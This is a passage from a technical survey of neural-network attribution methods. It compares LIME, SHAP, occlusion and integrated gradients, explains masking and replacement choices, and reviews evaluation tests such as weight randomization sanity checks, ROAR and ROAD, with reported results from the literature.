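The fit chooses a constant b₀ and one coefficient bᵢ per patch to minimise

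Σ π(S) × (b₀ + Σ bᵢ − u(S))² + Ω(b)

The outer sum runs over the copies and the inner sum over the patches visible in each copy. π(S) is the weight of the copy, and Ω is a penalty that can push small coefficients to zero.

A linear model fits badly when one feature's effect depends on another. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the score is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit is −0.25 plus 0.5 for each feature present. This predicts 0.75 for the original input, where the true score is 1, and −0.25 when both features are missing. LIME users should therefore check how well the linear model fits before relying on its coefficients.

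The weights look like a technical detail, but they determine what the coefficients mean. Covert and colleagues prove that without the penalty, LIME gives the same attributions as occlusion if π counts only the original and the copies with one feature missing. Equal weights for all sets give Banzhaf values. Shapley values require the weights

π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. These weights are infinite for the full set and the empty set, so the fit has to match the score exactly at both.

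Petsiuk and colleagues compared occlusion, LIME and RISE on ImageNet photographs with ResNet50. They measured deletion by blacking out pixels (lower scores are better) and insertion by restoring pixels to a blurred image (higher scores are better).

| Method | Network runs per image | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 442 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

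RISE performed best on both tests, but it used eight times as many runs as LIME and eighteen times as many as occlusion, so the results don't show which method is best for the same amount of computation. The deletion test also sets pixels to zero, as RISE's masks do, which may favour RISE.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, controlled for computation, usually allowing 1,000 passes per explanation. On text classifiers, they measured how much confidence a model lost when it saw only the selected words. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. LIME rates words individually, so its top-rated words need not form the best set. Random search also had the advantage of optimising the same quantity that the test measured. When the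 test removed the selected words instead, LIME beat random search in 7 of 10 comparisons.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, uses Shapley values. We start with every feature removed and restore the features one at a time in random order. Each feature receives the change in the score at the moment it returns, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. As a formula,

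φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

Shapley values are the only attributions calculated from the scores u(S) that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. Symmetry here means that two features receive equal attributions if they always have the same effect on u.

Covert and colleagues argue that Shapley values give the most complete explanation among the summaries they compare, though they acknowledge that the best choice may depend on the use. Two of the paper's three authors had created SHAP. The requirement that attributions add up to the total distinguishes Shapley values from Banzhaf values. For example, if a score is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4.

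An exact calculation generally needs all 2ᵈ sets of features. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples these sets and fits LIME's linear model with the Shapley weights. It fills in the missing features with values from other examples in the data, running the model once for each pairing of set and example. Explaining one prediction with 2,000 sets and 100 examples therefore takes 200,000 runs. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids these repeated runs by using the structure of the trees, so it remains practical with many features.

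### What each answer is good for

The functions min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) and max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) show how much the choice of method matters. Both have a score of 1 and a baseline of zero.

| Features kept | Score for min | Score for max |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The table below shows the attributions calculated from these scores by removing one feature at a time and by using Shapley values. The last row shows the results of integrated gradients.

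| Method | min at (1, 3) | max at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | undefined, since the path follows the kink |

Removing one feature at a time shows how much the score would change if only that feature were missing. This is the right test for an engineer who wants to know which sensor failure would stop a machine. If two sensors both read 1 and a failed sensor reads 0, either failure would stop a machine that runs on the minimum of the two readings, but neither would stop one that runs on the maximum, because the other sensor serves as a backup. The changes are not shares of the score, since they add up to 2 for the minimum and 0 for the maximum, while the score is 1 in both cases.

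Shapley values suit a user who wants to divide the score among the inputs. But they are the same for both functions, so the user can't tell from them whether both features are necessary or either one would be enough. To show the difference, a report could also give the change in score when each feature is removed alone.

Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit for min. This helps in deciding which input to increase, because the score would rise with x₁ but not with x₂. But anyone who concluded from this that x₂ could be left out would be wrong.

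Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement may come from calculation errors or poor approximations, but some is expected because the methods measure different effects.

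### What to put in place of the removed part

A network usually needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value. The simplest replacement is a fixed value such as grey or zero, but the shape of the covered region can then influence the classification. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background "balloon". *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion by Zhou and colleagues that uses a patch of random pixel values instead of grey.

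Meaningful and extremal perturbations blur the removed region. This avoids sharp edges, but Covert and colleagues object that large shapes such as mountains survive the blur. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often recover the content of a small blurred region from what remains of it and its surroundings. In that case, a small drop in the score doesn't show that the region was unimportant.

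Instead of one fixed value, a method can average the score over many possible values. There are two main ways to do this. The marginal version takes the missing values from other examples, whatever the remaining features are:

u(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S stands for the features that stay and X_rest for random values of the others. The conditional version averages only over examples that match the features that stay:

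u(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values agree if the features are independent but can differ greatly if the features are correlated. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and that both average zero. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are (1, 0) with the marginal version and (½, ½) with the conditional one. The conditional version gives credit to x₂ because knowing x₂ is enough to know what the model will return.

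Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version because they show that it is the only one consistent with the rules of probability. Its attributions describe how much information each feature carries about the output. This doesn't suit an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses an applicant's age, since age could get a large attribution even if the model never uses it. The marginal version gives the auditor the right answer here, but it requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = −1 with x₂ = 1. If a model uses both features, its output for such a combination may be arbitrary.

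KernelSHAP uses the marginal version by default. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) notes that SHAP's general approximations assume independent features. The conditional version is much harder to compute because few examples, if any, match a particular set of values exactly. Computing it usually requires another model to estimate the missing values.

### Why masked inputs can mislead

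Hase and colleagues argue that masked inputs are a problem because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the model never saw masked inputs in training, its response to them depends partly on its random starting weights and on settings unrelated to the data. The usual objection to masked inputs is that we can't tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues find this objection incomplete because, for one trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the change in score.

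One example is a classifier that learns to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, we replace the word with a special mask token and compare the scores. Every explanation therefore depends on the mask token's score, but no training example contained that token, so the data didn't determine that score. Another network with the same accuracy could score the mask token differently, which would change the attributions.

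Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random. They attributed differences in accuracy between methods to how strange the altered text was for the model, since every method removed the same words.

The two methods that worked best were replacing words with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them. Setting a word's embedding to zero, the text baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for integrated gradients, was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than using the mask token. Deleting the words from the text was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention.

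Averaging over plausible words from a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. This is surprising, since plausible text should look more natural than text full of masks. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the text looks, because it also falls when a replacement changes the meaning. If "wonderful" in "the film was wonderful" is replaced with "dull", the new sentence is ordinary, but the classifier's prediction will no longer match the original label.

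### Training on masked inputs and filling in content

To fix this, Hase and colleagues also trained the model on masked inputs. They added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5 to 50% of the words left. This doubled the number of inputs in each training batch and lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. But accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered any more.

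The training also gives u(S) a clearer meaning, because the model learns to treat a masked word as unknown. Covert and colleagues point out that a model trained this way with the usual classification loss learns to estimate the probability of the label given only the visible features.

Training on masked text had a large effect on tests of explanations. On BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages, removing the words found by random search lowered a standard model's confidence by 56 points on average, compared with only 32 points for the model trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues interpret this to mean that strange inputs make it too easy to lower a model's confidence. Part of the difference may instead arise because the training taught the model to answer using fewer words from the input.

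This remedy produces a new model, so it can't explain one that is already in use. Another option is to leave the original unchanged and train a second model to predict its outputs from partial inputs. This requires another round of training, and the attributions depend on how well the second model imitates the first. Hase and colleagues object similarly to testing explanations with a separate model, because the results may not hold for the model that does the task.

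Filling in plausible content works with an existing model. FIDO-CA, for example, uses an image generator to paint over the removed region before running the classifier. Each filled-in image requires another run of the generator, and if the generator tends to paint grass under every animal, the attributions will reflect that tendency. For text, Hase and colleagues left this approach out of their training experiments because it required too much computation.

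Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the first remedy into a language model from the start. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, is trained to restore words replaced with a mask token. The share of masked words varies from example to example, so the model regularly sees inputs with missing parts. To compute an input token's attribution, Madsen and colleagues replace it with the mask token and measure the change in the output's score before conversion to a probability.

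Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate how much masking lowers performance, because the model also has a component that routes predictions through human-readable concepts. The argument that masked inputs are in-distribution is based on how the model was trained, and benchmark performance doesn't measure whether the attributions are accurate.

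Familiar masks also do not solve the problem of redundant features. If a prompt states the same fact in two places, the user may have to mask both at once to find out that the fact matters.

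## The weight randomization test

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP change the input and leave the network alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues instead kept the same photograph, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the attribution map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

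"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" includes an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, as a warning example. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks strikingly similar to some attribution maps. Someone who judges a map by eye could mistake the outline of a bird for evidence of how the network recognised it.

### Randomizing weights and labels

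Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in three forms:

1. In cascading randomization, they re-initialised the top layer, the one nearest the output, and computed the map. They then continued one layer at a time until every weight in the network was random.
2. In independent randomization, they re-initialised a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else.
3. In the label test, they trained a second network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels.

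In the label test, the researchers trained each network until it classified more than 95% of its training images correctly. A network trained on shuffled labels could reach this accuracy only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If the attribution map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

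For ImageNet photographs, the weight randomization test used a trained Inception v3 network, randomized in 17 blocks. It also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The label test used only the small networks.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed attributions and the other their absolute values. A rank correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The third measure, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of each patch, and the fourth, HOG similarity, compares the directions of edges. As a check, the paper compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

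### Results for each method

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass reaches a ReLU. The resulting maps are much sharper than plain gradient maps, but they failed the test most clearly, showing no change on any of the networks however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The trained network's guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

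| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| SmoothGrad | Changes, but some edges remain | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outline remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but still highlights the digit |

The SmoothGrad entry comes from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which describes the map as turning into a noisy edge detector under random weights. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighting each channel by its average gradient. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Both Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation failed the test.

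Whether a method passes depends partly on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed high, close to the values for the two methods that failed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the bird in the photograph was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomized.

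### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both multiply a gradient by the pixel's value. Consider three pixels with made-up gradients before and after randomization:

| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

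If we ignore the signs, the pixels rank in the same order in both products, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the gradients are unrelated. The black pixel is zero in both maps, and the brightest pixel has the largest magnitude in both. With the signs, the order reverses and the correlation is −1. Over a whole photograph with random gradients, agreements and disagreements in sign largely cancel, so the correlation is near zero.

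Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet photographs without using a network. They multiplied each photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers and found that the two products still resembled each other. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, whose background is exactly zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, whatever the network's weights are. It adds that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

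According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the designers of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes if the test keeps the signs. The original results agree with this. The dispute is therefore about how people display the maps, and plotting absolute values discards the signs, which responded most clearly to the weights. Multiplying by the input is also reasonable for measuring how much each pixel contributes compared with black, since a black pixel then contributes nothing under any weights. But the outline of an object in such a map is weak evidence that the network learned to use the object.

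Edges can also appear without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a three-by-three filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a plain area, the nearby ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens with random filters too, so the edges come from the network's design.

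### Pictures with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a random network may highlight the digit, just as a good map for the trained network does. Similar maps would then be weak evidence against the method. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because many of its photographs show one centred object.

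They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of what is visible, and compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient:

- In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST digits, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete. On complete digits, the guided backpropagation map for this network clearly differed from the map for a random one.
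- In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object it needed.
- In the third, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its map highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps for a random network and for the same network before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs.

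Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights, at least when training changes which object matters. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but the espresso result is hard to explain otherwise. A user of the method still could not tell a trained X-ray network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that, since both methods pass on their tasks, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

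### Noise that passes and layers that stay

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two kinds of test that gave contradictory results. They used a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they replaced the 30 highest-rated patches of each image with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the fall in the score substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, however, guided backpropagation did worse than those three.

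One cause is the measure. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches. For two patches of unrelated noise the covariance is zero, which leaves almost nothing. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Speckled gradient maps benefit from the same effect, so a low similarity can come from the weights or from the noise, and the score can't separate the two.

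The other cause is that randomizing the top of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can use it, so a faithful map has to assign it zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized a VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five different sets of random weights. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and a golf ball, but not the lake or the grass.

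Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. If one unit's output is ten times another's and its random weight gives it a positive contribution to the next layer, then by their theorem the weaker unit has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In residual networks, part of the signal bypasses each layer. When they randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

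Most of Binder's team had also developed LRP, which does poorly in the test, but their arguments can be checked independently. The arguments are strong against tests that randomize one layer or only the top few. But they don't explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed similar after Adebayo and colleagues had replaced every weight, since no trained layer was left to preserve them. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they object to using the similarity scores to rank methods that pass.

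*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients for all the labels, not just the chosen one, to blank out irrelevant pixels. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the test. But randomizing the weights also randomizes which pixels get blanked out, so some of the improvement may come from added noise.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified versions of the test. Smooth MPRT averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with the increase in the map's complexity after the whole network is randomized. A method that always returned noise would show no increase, because its maps are as complex before randomization as after. However, a map that changed completely but remained equally complex would also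 show no increase, even though it clearly depended on the weights.

### A relevance map that ignored three layers

In January 2026, the test found a severe failure in a new version of LRP. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks without negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. This is possible because

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

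Their SplitLRP passes relevance back through this pair, and SplitCAM combines the pair's activations and gradients into a map. They re-initialised the last three layers of VGG16, the fully connected layers that turn visual features into class scores, and compared the maps from before and after. The table shows some of the results. A value of 1 means the map did not change.

| Method | Rank correlation (with signs) | HOG similarity | SSIM |
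|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Gradient × input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| Plain gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost identically whether the class scores came from trained or random layers. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make gradients explode so that changes in the last layers hardly matter. The result also resembles the collapse that Sixt and colleagues proved for the positive-only rule. Using SSIM alone would have missed the problem, because by that measure SplitLRP changed more than integrated gradients did.

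Zimmermann and Loho note that Binder and colleagues found important shortcomings in the test, and use it only as a complement to other measures. The caveat is reasonable, because the convolutional layers kept their trained weights and we should expect some similarity. But it can't explain a correlation of 1.00 when the correlation for integrated gradients fell to 0.10 on the same network. Zimmermann and Loho also claim that SplitCAM depends on the learned weights more than all the other methods they compared, particularly by rank correlation and SSIM. Their figures support this for SSIM, but by rank correlation, gradient times input changed more than every version of SplitCAM.

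SplitLRP still found objects well, as the positive-only rule had on the network that answers questions about pictures. In one version, the highest-rated pixel lay inside the object in 87% of images, compared with 68% for the better of two standard LRP settings.

### What passing and failing show

A failure is most informative when every weight is random. The map then reflects the image and the network's design, not what the network learned, so it is unsuitable for debugging that network on that task. The espresso experiment shows that the same method may still respond to training on another task. If only some layers are random, we also need to know how much the scores changed. A stable map is a fault if the scores changed completely, but it may be correct if they barely changed.

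Passing the test shows much less than failing it. If we reverse every sign in a gradient map, pixels that raise the score appear to lower it. But the reversed map changes exactly as much as the original when we randomize the weights, so it passes whenever the original does.

Researchers still conclude more from a pass than the test supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch contributes. The maps changed a lot, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result rules out a map that depends only on the image, but maps that highlighted the wrong regions could have changed just as much.

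## Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining

Randomizing the weights can't show whether a map highlights the right pixels. For that, researchers usually rely on a removal test.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a general procedure for photographs. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them one at a time with random values, starting with the region the map ranked highest. After 100 steps, 15.7% of the image was gone. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps and L is the number of steps, the result for one image is

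(1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ [S(x) − S(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k from 0 to L

The measure is the average drop in the network's score as pixels are removed, so a higher value is better. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP produced the largest drop, and gradient maps did worse than a random order of removal on one collection. The five researchers who ran the comparison had all helped to develop LRP.

Petsiuk and colleagues plot the model's class score against the share of pixels removed or restored, and use the area under each curve as the deletion or insertion score.

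### Missing evidence or a strange image

When pixels are removed, a network's accuracy may fall partly because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

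### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on normal images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed percentage of the pixels with the average colour, highest-ranked first.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
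4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels. With 18 rankings, this made 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. Two of the rankings, a random order and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector), were controls that ignore the network.

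The table shows some of the accuracies in percent. With unaltered images, the networks reached 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food 101. The SmoothGrad versions here average plain gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 10% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.11 | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 |
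| Edge detector | 59.73 | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 62.12 | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.79 | 60.30 | 62.64 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 | 59.76 | 62.59 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.44 | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.88 | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 41.71 | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 |

With 90% of the pixels removed, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order. SmoothGrad did worse still, since removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two points on either dataset. The squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad did far better than all the other methods. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 63.53% with the random order and only to 66.75–70.38% with the three basic methods, but to 11.09% with SmoothGrad-Squared and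 10.41% with VarGrad.

Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than the random order at every level of removal. In their own figures, however, guided backpropagation did slightly better than the random order on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. This level is arguably the closest to how people use a map, since they look at the brightest pixels.

The signs of the values probably explain part of the poor result. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so removing the top 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative gradients, and the network responds strongly to those too. In the table, SmoothGrad's lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels was about as useful to a new network (65.02%) as its highest-ranked tenth (64.64%), which fits this explanation. When they squared the values before ranking, the three basic methods became slightly better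 than random, so "barely better than random" is the fairer description of maps that show absolute values.

Squaring alone does not explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had no explanation for it, but noticed that both methods removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

### The retrained network is a different network

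ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the original network that the maps explain. Suppose ROAR is applied to the horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag. A faithful map marks the tag, so ROAR removes it from every picture. The new network then learns to recognise horses by their shape and accuracy hardly falls, so ROAR rates the faithful map poorly.

The same thing can happen whenever an image repeats information, as photographs usually do. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone. They tested several levels of removal partly for this reason, expecting accuracy to drop suddenly when the last copy disappears. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network.

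Their case for retraining includes a test on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which are related to the label. They removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 unrelated ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held steady until all 12 were gone.

However, the example also supports the objection. All 16 features contain a multiple of the same random noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 unrelated features to cancel that noise in the other 4. The original model depends on those 12 features, so its accuracy falls when they are removed. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the 4 related features alone. The ranking poorly describes where the data hold information about the label, which is what ROAR measures, but it describes the model better.

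### Holes that reveal the class

On Birdsnap, retrained models reached 55.47% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed in the order given by guided backpropagation, and 59.76% when 90% were removed. Removing more pixels can't add information to those that remain, so the extra accuracy may come from the pattern of the removed pixels.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this pattern can reveal a great deal. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side. A retrained network can then use the hole's position to answer correctly, and the good map again scores badly.

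They make the point precisely with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask still adds once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the mask can be read off the image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

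To find out how much masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from integrated gradients averaged as in SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

This gives a second explanation for SmoothGrad's odd results in ROAR. A mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high whether the highest-ranked pixels are removed or kept. The method then scores very poorly when they are removed and very well when they are kept, as SmoothGrad does on Birdsnap.

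### An alternative without retraining

To fix this, Rong and colleagues fill in the removed pixels so that they are hard to see. They estimate each one as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

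They compared eight methods on CIFAR-10: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each in its plain, SmoothGrad, squared and variance versions. The table shows the rank correlation between different tests' rankings of these methods.

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | Estimated from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
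| With and without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the best-scoring method depended on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. When they were replaced with estimated values, the tests mostly agreed, and retraining made little difference. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD evaluated one method in 33 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

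Replacing the removed pixels with estimates instead of a fixed colour also changed the ranking of the methods. In tests that removed the highest-ranked pixels first and retrained the network, the plain version of integrated gradients ranked first and the SmoothGrad version last when a fixed colour was used. With estimated pixels, the SmoothGrad version ranked first, followed by the plain, squared and variance versions. This order is nearly the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues had found, so the preference for squared and variance versions does not hold in general.

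### A preference for solid patches

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, with two rankings that use no network, one removing random pixels and the other a single random rectangle. With half of each image removed, accuracy was 70.99% for the pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle, because a retrained network can work around scattered missing pixels much better than one large missing region.

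Any method whose maps form solid patches therefore has an advantage over a random order, regardless of whether the patches are in the right place. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, so this advantage may explain some of their lead in ROAR. A fairer control for them would be a random patch of the same size and shape.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps slightly, which requires no knowledge of the model or the image. They tested nine kinds of map, including an edge detector and a random one, on three datasets at three levels of removal. Blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect of smoothing. On CIFAR-10,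 accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels highlighted by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had been removed, while the coarse maps of Grad-CAM did well. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought them level with Grad-CAM.

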